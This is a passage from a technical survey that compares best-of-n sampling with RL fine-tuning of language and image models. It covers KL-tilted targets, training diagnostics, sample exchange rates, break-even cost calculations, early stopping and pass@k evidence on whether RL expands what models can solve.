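The effect of β depends on how good the reference model already is. With a pass-or-fail reward of 1 or 0, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β). Dymetman calculates that reaching a 90% success rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference model succeeds 10% of the time and β = 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Choosing a target success rate and deriving β from it is easier to interpret than choosing β directly, but it requires an estimate of the reference model's success rate.

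### How close the target is to best-of-n

The distributions in the last two columns of the table diverge equally from the reference model. The tilted distribution has the higher proxy score because no distribution at that divergence can score higher. But its true quality is half that of best-of-16, because it gives the exploit more than twice as much probability.

The results differ because tilting uses the size of each score, while selection uses only the order. Raising D's score to 3,000 would give D practically all of the tilted distribution. Selection also can't multiply any answer's probability by more than n, because an answer with probability q appears among n draws with probability at most nq. At β = 0.5, tilting multiplies D's probability by 34. The example favours selection because it puts the error at the top of the scale. Using the size of the scores helps when large score differences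 reflect large differences in quality.

If the reward depends only on rank, the two methods almost coincide. Let F(y) again be the share of the reference distribution that scores no higher than y. When every individual answer is very unlikely, as with long text, the best-of-n probability is close to

$$n\,F(y)^{n-1}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\ln F(y)}$$

The best-of-n distribution is a tilted distribution with reward ln F(y) and β = 1/(n − 1). It therefore solves the KL-regularised problem for ln F(y), which falls steeply for low-ranked answers and is nearly flat near the top, instead of for the original reward.

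Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask which policy has the highest win rate against the reference model at a given divergence. If F(y) is the chance that answer y beats a fresh draw from the reference model, the best policy is a tilted distribution with F(y) as its reward. Best-of-n has a win rate within one percentage point of that optimum for every n. The gap is widest at n = 2, where the optimum is 67.6% and best-of-2 reaches 66.7% by their formulas. Best-of-n is therefore a natural training target, and Gui and colleagues also train a model to imitate it.

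With a pass-or-fail verifier, best-of-n and tilting can match exactly on a single prompt. Both raise the total probability of the correct answers and keep their relative proportions, so for any n, some β gives the same distribution. That β depends on the prompt, however. If the reference model is correct 10% of the time, best-of-16 and tilting with β = 0.27 both raise that to 81%. If it is correct 1% of the time, the same settings give 15% for best-of-16 and 29% for tilting.

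*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a link between best-of-n and the tilted distribution that keeps the original scores. It assumes that the model draws each token independently from one fixed distribution and that the reward is a sum of per-token contributions. If n grows as e^(mδ) for answers of m tokens, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted distribution with a budget of δ nats per token goes to zero as m increases. Real models don't generate tokens independently, and the required n grows exponentially with answer length. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs about 22,000 samples. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the analysis to models in which each token depends on earlier ones.

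Yang and colleagues also compared the two distributions numerically, using random probabilities and rewards. With more than 1,000 possible answers, the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, it stayed below 0.5 nats. Even a small divergence can matter, though. In the four-answer example, best-of-16 is only 0.18 nats from the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 but has twice the true quality.

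At a fixed n, best-of-n cannot be guaranteed in general to come close to the best trade-off between reward and divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives a case with three answers in which ordinary best-of-n stays far from that trade-off until n reaches about 50. The soft variant picks among the n draws at random, with weights that grow exponentially with the score. As n grows, its distribution approaches the tilted distribution, and the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Soft best-of-n can therefore approximate the tilted distribution without training.

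### Why trained models miss the target

Training would end at the tilted distribution if the optimiser could set every answer's probability freely and had unlimited time. In practice, training starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, often because the compute budget runs out or held-out scores stop improving. The number of steps then limits drift from the reference model as much as β does.

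The policy also uses one set of weights for all prompts. An update that helps with one problem changes the probabilities on others, so training cannot adjust each prompt's distribution separately. The model may also be unable to represent some targets. Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each of which can take three values. The verifier accepts the nine of 27 possible sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy conditions the last token only on the middle one, so it can't represent the target, which spreads its probability over all nine. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one of them.

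A real language model can look back at every earlier token, so this restriction doesn't apply to it. But Dymetman found that training could also collapse at small β even when the policy could represent the target, because the steep early gradient towards passing answers pulled the policy away from it. This gives a reason to expect that large models will tend to collapse, but doesn't prove that they must.

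Lambert reports that the KL penalty has also become less common with the move to verifiable rewards, and that many reasoning recipes switch it off. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues for doing this. A reward model learns from answers collected under the reference policy, which gives developers a reason to stay near that policy, but a verifier has no such dependence. Doing so also removes the need to keep the reference model in memory. But without the penalty, the objective scores a policy that always writes the same correct answer as highly as one that writes many different correct answers. The optimiser, the starting point and chance then determine which of these policies training produces.

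Even with the penalty, an implementation may not optimise the objective as written. GRPO usually adds a separate penalty for each token to the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) points out that this leaves out part of the gradient, because each token also affects how far the rest of the answer will drift. Developers also have to estimate the divergence from samples, and the estimate can miss obvious changes. Gui and colleagues found that some models trained directly on preference pairs wrote answers nearly twice as long as before, but the estimated divergence did not reflect this well.

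The sampled answers rarely come from exactly the policy being trained. Large systems generate answers on some GPUs while they update the weights on others, so the samples can be several updates old. The generation and training software can also compute slightly different token probabilities from identical weights. A common correction weights each token by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability when it was sampled, with this ratio capped at about 2 so that rare large values don't dominate the update.

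### What goes wrong, and where it shows

Selection has few settings, and a bad value harms only the queries that use it. RL training adds a learning rate, a group size, a clipping range, a number of steps per batch, a KL penalty and a rule for averaging over tokens. A bad combination can ruin a run that has taken days. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) pairs common warning signs with the first things to check. The table lists these pairs along with causes described above and the problem of cut-off answers, which Lambert discusses.

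| What the log shows | Likely cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward stays at zero | No sampled answer passes, or the scorer fails to read correct ones | Spread of rewards within groups; the code that extracts the final answer |
| Reward is above zero, but the solve rate stays flat | Tasks beyond the model's reach, or too few successes to learn from | pass@k of the reference model on the training prompts |
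| Training reward rises while held-out accuracy falls | Reward exploitation, or partial rewards that outweigh correctness | Each part of the reward separately; a sample of high-scoring answers |
| Entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability over next tokens) collapses, then shoots up | Collapse onto a few answers, then an unstable correction | Entropy, reward spread and answer length, plotted together |
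| Probability ratios spike | Outdated samples, or a mismatch between generation and training software | The largest ratio in each batch |
| More answers hit the length limit | Rambling; reward models score cut-off text unpredictably | Share of unfinished answers, and whether they incur a penalty |

Ratio spikes are a particular problem for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small numerical difference can send a token to different subnetworks and sharply change its probability. For these models, Verma also recommends tracking how evenly tokens are spread across the subnetworks.

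A rising reward curve is weak evidence that training is working. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Small test sets can also mislead. The ranking in one comparison changed when Verma expanded it from 36 samples to 500. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points with 36 questions and about 2 with 500, so the smaller test could not have detected most of the gains from a training run. Verma worked with one or a few GPUs, and the largest laboratories may encounter these problems in a different order.

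## How many samples one trained answer is worth, and when training pays back

In tests of WebGPT, a web-browsing system, a reward model picked the best of 64 answers sampled from the supervised model. Human judges preferred these answers to the supervised model's single answers 68% of the time. They preferred single answers from a model trained by RL on the same reward model to those same single answers only 58% of the time. Picking the best of the RL model's answers brought little improvement over picking the best of the supervised model's.

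Nakano and colleagues suggested several reasons for the gap. Selection used 64 attempts at each question, while the RL model had one. More attempts also meant visiting more websites, and the reward model could then compare the results. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from supervised models, with or without selection, so its scores may have been less reliable on the RL model's answers. RL also needed hyperparameter tuning, which selection didn't. They did not test these explanations separately.

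Combining the methods may have failed because both optimised the same reward model, so selection further optimised a score that training had already raised. RL also made the model's answers less varied, so there was less to choose from. Nakano and colleagues proposed training a model specifically for selection, and Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) later did so in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*.

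At a fixed amount of compute per question, Nakano and colleagues' most efficient systems used a moderate n. Extra draws quickly become less useful. Going from one draw to two raises the highest possible win rate by 17 percentage points, while going from 64 to 128 adds less than one. Beyond some n, which varies by task, a larger model is a better use of compute. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters was almost always a better use of compute than one with 8 billion on programming-contest problems, but not on every benchmark.

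*AlpacaFarm* (2023) reports the opposite ranking for a 7-billion-parameter model that follows general instructions. Human judges compared each version's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. They preferred the PPO-trained model's answers 55.1% of the time, the best-of-1,024 answers 50.7% and the starting model's answers 44.3%, with standard errors of just under two points. Best-of-n may have done better with fewer than 1,024 samples, since win rates in that experiment eventually fell as optimisation continued. PPO also tended to lengthen answers, and the judges liked longer ones.

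### Defining the exchange rate

A comparison at one value of n shows which method won there, but not how many samples would have produced a tie. The exchange rate is the smallest n at which best-of-n from the untrained model is as good as one answer from the RL-trained model:

$$n^* = \min\{n \ge 1 : A(n) \ge a_{\mathrm{RL}}\}$$

A(n) is the quality of best-of-n with a particular scorer, and a_RL is the quality of a single answer from the trained model. A better scorer lowers the exchange rate, which is the number of samples needed to match one trained answer, without changing either model.

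For a single prompt and a perfect verifier, the pass@n formula gives the number of samples the untrained model needs to match one answer from the trained model. If the untrained model is correct with probability p and the trained model with probability q, that number is n = ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. When q = 0.6, selection needs 5 samples if p = 0.2 and 46 if p = 0.02.

An average over prompts can hide large differences between them. Suppose the trained model solves 90% of a test set, but the untrained model cannot solve 20% of the prompts however many answers it samples. Best-of-n then cannot exceed 80%, so no n matches the trained model on the whole set, even if three or four samples would match it on most of the prompts.

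### A direct measurement on images

In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, Bhatnagar (2026) measured how many images from the original generator one image from the trained generator is worth. The main comparison was between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version of it trained with Flow-GRPO, an adaptation of GRPO to images. The training reward came from GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the objects, counts, colours and positions in an image. Bhatnagar tested both models on 398 new prompts, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

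The scorer, called the picker in this study, was a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. For each image it answered one yes/no question about whether the image matched the prompt, and the image with the highest probability of "yes" was selected. An image counted as correct only if it passed two further checks, one by a vision-language model from a different family, which assessed each object and property separately, and one by an object detector.

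Bhatnagar fixed the picker, the main test and a budget of 16 images before generating any test images, and tuned the base model for best-of-16 on separate prompts. Three people who did not know the study's hypotheses also labelled images, without being told which model had made each one.

According to the two automatic judges, a single image from the base model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, and a single image from the RL model for 68.0%. With a perfect picker, which returns a correct image whenever the batch contains one, the base model matched one RL image at a batch size of n = 7.5 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0), interpolated between whole numbers. With the practical picker, best-of-16 reached 58.8%, which was 9.3 points below one RL image (interval 5.7 to 12.8 points). Doubling the batch to 32 raised the figure only to 60.3%.

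Most of the shortfall came from the picker. A correct image was among the 16 for 75.6% of prompts, but for about one prompt in six the picker chose a wrong image when a correct one was available. The same picker also improved the RL model's results, from 68.0% with one image to 77.8% with 16. This differs from the WebGPT result, possibly because the picker here was not the reward used in training.

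The overall gap also depends heavily on the type of prompt. The table shows the share of selected base images that people judged correct minus the share for one RL image, in percentage points. A negative number means RL did better.

| How the base image was chosen | n | All 398 prompts | 319 without a position | 79 with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter picker, first check | 16 | −5.5 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
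| 8-billion-parameter picker, second check | 16 | −6.5 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38-billion-parameter picker | 16 | −2.3 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Verdicts of the automatic judges | 8 | −9.3 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Verdicts of the automatic judges | 32 | −4.8 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person looking through the images | 8 | 0.0 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

When the prompt didn't specify a position, people found a correct image among three base model images about as often as a single RL model image was correct. When it did, they found a correct image among eight base model images for 52% of prompts, while a single RL model image was correct for 92%. The base model usually gets the layout wrong, so choosing among its images more accurately helps little. The person searching saw the base model's images one after another, which may have favoured that model somewhat, but the difference between the two kinds of prompt appears in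 every row.

RL also did worse than best-of-16 on prompts that asked for exact numbers of two kinds of object. People judged the best-of-16 image correct 18 percentage points more often than a single RL image. This may be because the RL model's training prompts asked for a count of only one kind of object.

### How the judge changes the answer

The main result differed between the two automatic judges, so Bhatnagar added the human checks. On the images from the first check, best-of-16 trailed by 5.5 points in the human judgments and by 10.8 points with the detector, but led by 0.5 points with the vision-language judge.

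The detector passed 90% of the RL images that people called correct, but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images. It works much like the reward used in RL training, so it may favour images made to satisfy that reward. The vision-language judge favoured the best-of-16 images instead, passing 35% of the wrong ones and 19% of the wrong RL images. A similar model had picked those best-of-16 images, so the remaining mistakes tended to be ones that such models miss.

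In text, too, a judge can overrate the trained model if it resembles the training reward, or best-of-n if it resembles the selection scorer. In a related case in *AlpacaFarm*, GPT-4 with a single prompt supplied the preferences for both training and evaluation, and best-of-1,024 came out well ahead of PPO, contrary to the human result.

### What is known for language models

The figure of about eight is specific to these image models, prompts and training runs. Every image takes the same amount of compute to generate, whereas a trained language model may write much longer answers than an untrained one. The picker added only about 2% to the compute for each image, but a text reward model can be as large as the generator. Selection needs both a correct candidate and a scorer that can find it, and this is the result that depends least on images.

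In a second task, Bhatnagar asked the models to render a given phrase inside an image and used the text-recognition software that supplied the RL reward as the picker. The base model matched the RL-trained model at n = 5.6, according to the vision-language judge alone. Writing code against a good test suite resembles this task because a strong scorer is available for each new query. Open-ended advice is more like the main experiment, where the picker often failed to choose the correct image.

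Language-model comparisons mostly give only limits on how many samples one trained answer is worth. The number was below 64 for WebGPT and for GopherCite on both sets of questions, because best-of-64 beat the RL model in each case. It may be much higher on other tasks. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a model to write formal program specifications, the starting model solved 85.7% of problems in 256 attempts, while the RL model solved 88.2% in eight.

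*Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that a weaker early checkpoint would need between a million and a hundred million samples to catch up with later checkpoints at writing code for drawings. The paper extrapolates this figure from smaller numbers of samples and gives the early and later checkpoints the same number of attempts, so the figure doesn't measure how many samples a single trained answer is worth.

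A team can measure its own rate by drawing a large batch of answers from the untrained model for each test question and estimating the results for every smaller n from that batch, as described earlier. It should select answers with the scorer it will use in production, then have a different judge or human reviewers evaluate the selected answers. It should also report results by type of question, since a few difficult types can account for most of the gap.

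### Deriving the break-even point

Let T be the one-off cost of training, g the cost of generating one untrained answer, s the cost of scoring it and h the cost of generating one trained answer. After M queries, selection has cost Mn(g + s) and training has cost T + Mh. The two totals are equal at

$$M^* = \frac{T}{n(g+s) - h}$$

If the denominator is zero or negative, compute savings on queries never make up for the compute used in training. This can happen when n is small and the trained model writes long answers.

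In Bhatnagar's study, an image from either model took 1.75 seconds on an A100 GPU, and scoring took 0.04 seconds. A training run of 1,000 GPU-hours is 3.6 million GPU-seconds, so with n = 16

$$M^* = \frac{3{,}600{,}000}{16 \times 1.79 - 1.75} \approx 134{,}000 \text{ prompts}$$

The actual training run probably took about 2,000 GPU-hours, according to the owner of the Flow-GRPO code, which doubles the break-even point to about 267,000 prompts. A newer method reached a similar GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster H100 GPUs. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, training would break even after about 36,000 prompts.

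These figures compare systems of unequal quality, because one RL image was better overall than best-of-16. For a comparison at equal quality, n should be the number of samples the production scorer needs to match one trained answer. On prompts that don't specify a position, a person needed only about three images to match one RL image. Selecting from that few takes far less compute than at n = 16, so training takes much longer to save as much compute as it used.

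### A worked text example

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) gives rough costs for a text model. Repeating an RL run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000 at $0.50 per hour. Serving the trained model cost about $0.005 per mathematics problem. The example below uses both figures to illustrate break-even points, assuming that an untrained answer also costs $0.005 and that scoring each answer costs $0.0005.

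| n | Trained answer costs the same | Trained answer costs twice as much | Trained answer costs four times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 588,000 queries | 833,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 16 | 120,000 | 128,000 | 147,000 |
| 64 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 30,000 |

Answer length matters most when one trained answer is worth only a few untrained ones. If four untrained answers match one trained answer, but the trained answer is long enough to take four times as much compute as each untrained one, training saves almost no compute when the model is used.

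Whether training pays back also depends on how long the model is expected to be in use. A service with 1,000 queries a day would take about four months to reach the break-even point of 120,000 queries. If the team plans to adopt a new base model after three months, it would have to pay for another training run before the first broke even. At 100,000 queries a day, the same run would break even in just over a day.

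Smaller training runs break even after far fewer queries. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts the arithmetic in a GRPO run on a model with about three billion parameters. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations. Training on it adds 6N for the policy update and 2N for the reference model in the KL penalty, for a total of 10N. The run generated 19,200 answers, so training took as much arithmetic as sampling about 96,000 answers. Best-of-16 generates 15 more answers per query than the trained model does. If answers have the same length and scoring is free, the run breaks even after about 6,400 queries. Scoring with a reward model as large as the generator would reduce that to about 3,100. Arithmetic is only a rough guide to price, since generation often leaves part of a GPU idle.

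The GPU time for RL may be a small part of T. *ML-Agent* (2025), which trains an agent for machine-learning tasks, puts the total cost before use at $322.81. Collecting demonstrations from a stronger model cost $214.47, supervised fine-tuning $79.20 and RL only $29.14. The agent typically recovered this cost after a few thousand runs, but that is relative to prompting other models, not to best-of-n.

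Some published training figures are estimates, so they also need checking. The developers of one family of RL models gave no training times, so *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) estimates them from another project's runs and multiplies by 1.5 to 2 to allow for PPO's extra network. Changing T by a factor of 1.5 to 2 changes the break-even point by the same factor.

### Latency and parallel sampling

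Generating sixteen answers doesn't necessarily take sixteen times as long as generating one. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that the number of answers has little effect on waiting time when the hardware can generate and score them all in parallel. A batch too large for one GPU needs several GPUs or has to run in stages.

Parallel sampling can also reduce the GPU time per answer. At each step a GPU has to read the model's weights from memory, and a larger batch shares each read among more answers. *Large Language Monkeys* cites this as an advantage of repeated sampling over single attempts. A busy service may benefit little, because it already fills its batches with different users' queries.

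The user still has to wait for the longest answer. If one answer in ten is twice the usual length, a batch of 16 contains at least one such answer 81% of the time. A length limit or a deadline prevents long delays, but it may remove answers to the hardest questions, which often need more reasoning.

*Small RL Controller, Large Language Model* (2026) trains a small controller to decide when to sample more answers. The paper measures compute by total tokens and latency by sequential tokens. Sixteen 500-token answers sampled in one parallel batch use 8,000 total tokens but only 500 sequential ones. Sampling four at a time and stopping after two rounds halves compute to 4,000 total tokens but doubles latency to 1,000 sequential tokens.

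Some methods get better answers from an untrained model without a scorer, but they are slower. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes power sampling, which repeatedly revises parts of an answer to favour text to which the model already assigns high probability. On MATH-500 it generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also found that its inference time was considerably longer.

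### Stopping early

With a reliable verifier, a system can stop at the first correct answer and lose nothing. If each answer is correct with probability p and the limit is n, the average number of draws is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}$$

For n = 16, this gives 3.3 draws at p = 0.3, 8.1 at p = 0.1 and 14.9 at p = 0.01. Stopping early saves most of the 16 draws on easy questions but almost none on very hard ones.

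A reward model has no natural passing mark, so the system needs another rule. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, borrow one from Pandora's Box, a problem in which a person pays to open boxes with unknown prizes and keeps the best. If each answer costs c in units of reward, the best policy stops when the top score reaches the threshold τ that satisfies

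$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r-\tau,\,0)\big] = c$$

At that threshold, the expected improvement from one more draw equals its cost. In the four-answer example, c = 0.1 gives τ = 1.1, so the system keeps drawing until it gets C or D, which takes ten draws on average. At c = 0.2 the threshold falls to 0.775, so the system also accepts B and needs only 2.5 draws on average. At c = 0.005 the threshold rises to 2.5, and the system keeps drawing until it gets D, the exploit. The rule balances cost against the proxy score, so a very low cost per draw can make the outcome worse.

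In practice, the distribution of scores for a new prompt is unknown. Kalayci and colleagues' algorithm draws a minimum number of answers, estimates the upper tail from the scores above the median, and updates the estimate after every draw. It is designed to set the threshold a little high while the estimate is uncertain.

Scores also have different ranges on different prompts, so the algorithm compares each score with κ, an estimate of the prompt's 99th-percentile score. It converts a score r into an acceptance rate of 2eʳ/(eʳ + e^κ), capped at 1. An answer one point below κ has an acceptance rate of 0.54. Teams that cannot say how much quality is worth can set a target acceptance rate instead.

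Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. It matched the quality of fixed best-of-n with 15% to 35% fewer answers, and the reduction was largest at the strictest quality targets. However, the algorithm draws answers one at a time, so the user waits longer than if they were all drawn in parallel.

### Dropping weak candidates

Sun and colleagues save compute by stopping low-scoring answers before they are finished. Their method, speculative rejection, starts far more answers than the GPU has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the system drops a set fraction with the lowest scores. The system repeats this step whenever memory runs low again. Once the remaining answers are finished, it returns the highest-scoring complete answer.

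Stopping low-scoring answers early works only if early scores predict final ones. For one prompt, Sun and colleagues generated 1,000 answers and scored each after 256 tokens. Stopping every answer that scored lower at that point than the eventual winner did would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. In live use, the winner isn't known in advance, so the cut-offs are less precise.

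On instructions from AlpacaFarm, ordinary best-of-n needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the reward that speculative rejection achieved on one GPU, at similar latency. The savings apply to searches over hundreds or thousands of candidates. A team using n = 16 may already fit the batch on one GPU and has less to gain. Scoring unfinished answers may also work badly for long reasoning, where an answer can look promising until a mistake near the end.

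Bhatnagar's results show that a small test can overstate the savings. One setting scored all 16 images after 8 of 40 generation steps and finished only the best. It used 31% as much compute as full best-of-16 and scored 1.2 points lower on 87 development prompts, but 7.2 points lower on the 398 test prompts. Waiting until step 16 and finishing two images matched full best-of-16 with 53% of the compute, but Bhatnagar identified that setting only after seeing the test results.

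### Costs that are not compute

Selection works with any model that can return several answers, including one behind a paid API. RL training needs access to the weights or a provider that offers training as a service. A team that trains its own model may also have to host it. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* notes that hosting is a disadvantage for services with light or irregular traffic, because dedicated GPUs cost money even when idle. Four GPUs at $0.50 an hour each cost $48 a day, or nearly five cents per query at 1,000 queries a day. That would offset more than half of the 8.3 cents per query that training saves over best-of-16 in the example above.

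Training also takes more staff time. Verma describes a search agent whose reward needed debugging across five versions, and six software-engineering runs in which the first collapsed and later ones were stable but didn't learn. Failed runs count toward T, so if a team needs three full training runs to get a usable model, the break-even point triples.

If reviewers find that the scorer favours long answers, a team that uses selection can correct the scorer and see the effect on the next query. The team should also recheck n, the number of answers sampled per query, because the best value may be higher or lower with the new scorer. A trained model keeps the old scorer's bias toward long answers until the team retrains it, probably from an earlier checkpoint.

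A team can restore the original system immediately by turning selection off. Reversing RL training is also simple if the team has kept the old weights, but it removes the useful changes along with the bad ones. Some teams train an adapter, a small set of additional weights that they can store separately and remove. The RL image model in Bhatnagar's study was originally an adapter, and merging it into the main weights made generating each RL image take exactly as much compute as generating a base image.

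## Whether training reaches answers that repeated sampling misses

Selection can return only answers that the reference model already produces. RL training might reach answers that the reference model doesn't produce, because it changes the model that generates them. But it might only make the model more likely to give correct answers that it already gave occasionally. In that case, repeated sampling with a good enough scorer could replace training.

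Whether repeated sampling finds an answer depends on how many samples are drawn. A model that samples without truncation gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so with unlimited draws it would eventually write any proof. In practice, it matters whether a correct answer turns up within hundreds or thousands of draws, or only within billions.

### Reading a pass@k curve

The usual test compares pass@k for the reference model and the RL-trained model as k grows. Suppose a benchmark has 100 problems. The reference model solves each of 80 problems with probability 0.1 per sample and never solves the other 20. Training raises the probability to 0.5 on 70 of those 80 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 10.

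| k | Reference model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% |
| 4 | 28% | 66% |
| 16 | 65% | 70% |
| 64 | 80% | 70% |

With one draw, the trained model is more than four times as accurate as the reference model, but from k = 20 onwards the reference model solves more problems. When curves cross like this, training has made some correct answers more frequent and lost others. If the trained model stays ahead at every k, it may have gained answers that the reference model cannot reach within the number of draws tested.

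### Where the curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a large scale by comparing Qwen and Llama reference models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RL with a verifier. On six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models scored higher with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the reference models overtook them within tens to hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter reference model led by about nine points at k = 128. The pattern was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

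The specific problems each model solved support the same conclusion. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter reference model solved 23 when sampled many times. The trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that the reference model had missed but failed on four that the reference model had solved.

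In one run by Yue and colleagues, 450 steps of training raised single-answer accuracy on the training problems from 9.9% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 samples, from 67.2% to 64.3%. On held-out problems, pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. They also raised the trained model's temperature to restore its variety, but it still solved fewer problems than the base model when many answers were sampled, so the loss of variety explains only part of the decline.

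They also compared six RL algorithms on the held-out problems. For each algorithm, using a perfect verifier to choose among 256 answers from the reference model would have scored more than 40 points higher than taking a single answer from the trained model.

One explanation is that GRPO learns nothing from a problem until the model samples a correct answer. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, doesn't have this limit. In the same study, a distilled model scored clearly higher than its reference model at every k.

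*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a smaller test on 29 school-level problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. With random sampling, the model before RL solved 23.5% of them on the first draw and all 29 within 64 draws. Testing it only on its most likely tokens had made these problems seem much harder for it than they were.

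### Lucky answers

In mathematics, a verifier usually checks only the final answer, so a model can pass with faulty reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time.

Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand to see whether correct answers came from guessing. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math problems, they checked those that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The reference model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the counts were five of six and four of six. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

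Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) disagree. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they use a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the final answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained by RL, using a smaller reasoning model as the judge. On ordinary pass@k, the original model caught up with the trained one, as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the original model's training data ended.

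The advantage was much less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the reference model solved most problems within a few attempts, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva. A lenient judge could distort the result at large k, since one wrongly approved solution is enough to count a problem as solved. Wen and colleagues therefore had the judge assess each solution several times, and the trained model scored well even when they required every verdict to be positive.

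They also show why a reward for final answers can improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time, and a fifth of the sampled solutions are sound. GRPO then gives sound solutions an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward checks only the answer. But this works only if some sampled solutions are already sound, so it doesn't show that training can create them. In their training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

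### Finite samples and sampling settings

Failing in every draw doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. If K independent draws all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success probability p comes from setting (1 − p)^K to 0.05:

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/K}$$

If a model fails a problem 64 times in 64 attempts, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence. This limit falls to 1.2% after 256 failures and 0.3% after 1,024. A problem that a study calls unsolvable after 64 attempts may therefore be solvable within a few hundred.

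Yue and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which may prevent some correct solutions from appearing at any k. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends interpreting pass@k with caution because it is sensitive to such settings.

### Larger models and longer training

That paper also finds that the result depends on model size. On AIME, the curves for its 7-billion-parameter models crossed, but at 32 billion parameters the RL-trained model stayed ahead throughout. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues found a crossing on AIME 2024 with a different 32-billion-parameter RL-trained model.

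Earlier experiments may also have stopped training too early. ProRL's developers, who studied prolonged RL training, suggested that these experiments covered a single domain and ended before the model had explored much. Wen and colleagues describe ProRL's results as mixed, because new reasoning patterns appeared but the developers acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Another project, AceReason-Nemotron, showed a clearer gain, which Wen and colleagues report for values of k up to 1,024. The gain persisted on a recent set of programming problems, where guessing rarely works.

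In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after it had apparently levelled off. Formatting changed first and reasoning improved more slowly, so a short run may show mostly the formatting changes. Accuracy was measured on single answers, so the gain doesn't show whether the untrained model could have matched it by sampling more answers.

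Many of these studies share a weakness because they use Qwen2.5 models. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists contaminated training data among the possible confounders and notes that even spurious rewards improve Qwen2.5. If the reference model has already seen the test problems, repeated sampling may recover memorised answers and make the model look more capable than it is.

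### When many steps have to go right

The survey also cites a finding that RL changes only 1% to 4% of tokens, always to one of the reference model's five most likely choices. RL can still add a lot, because the effects of small changes multiply over a long answer. Suppose a task needs ten correct steps and the reference model gets each one right 10% of the time. Each step is easy to sample on its own, but the model completes the whole task only about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the model completes the task 11% of the time.

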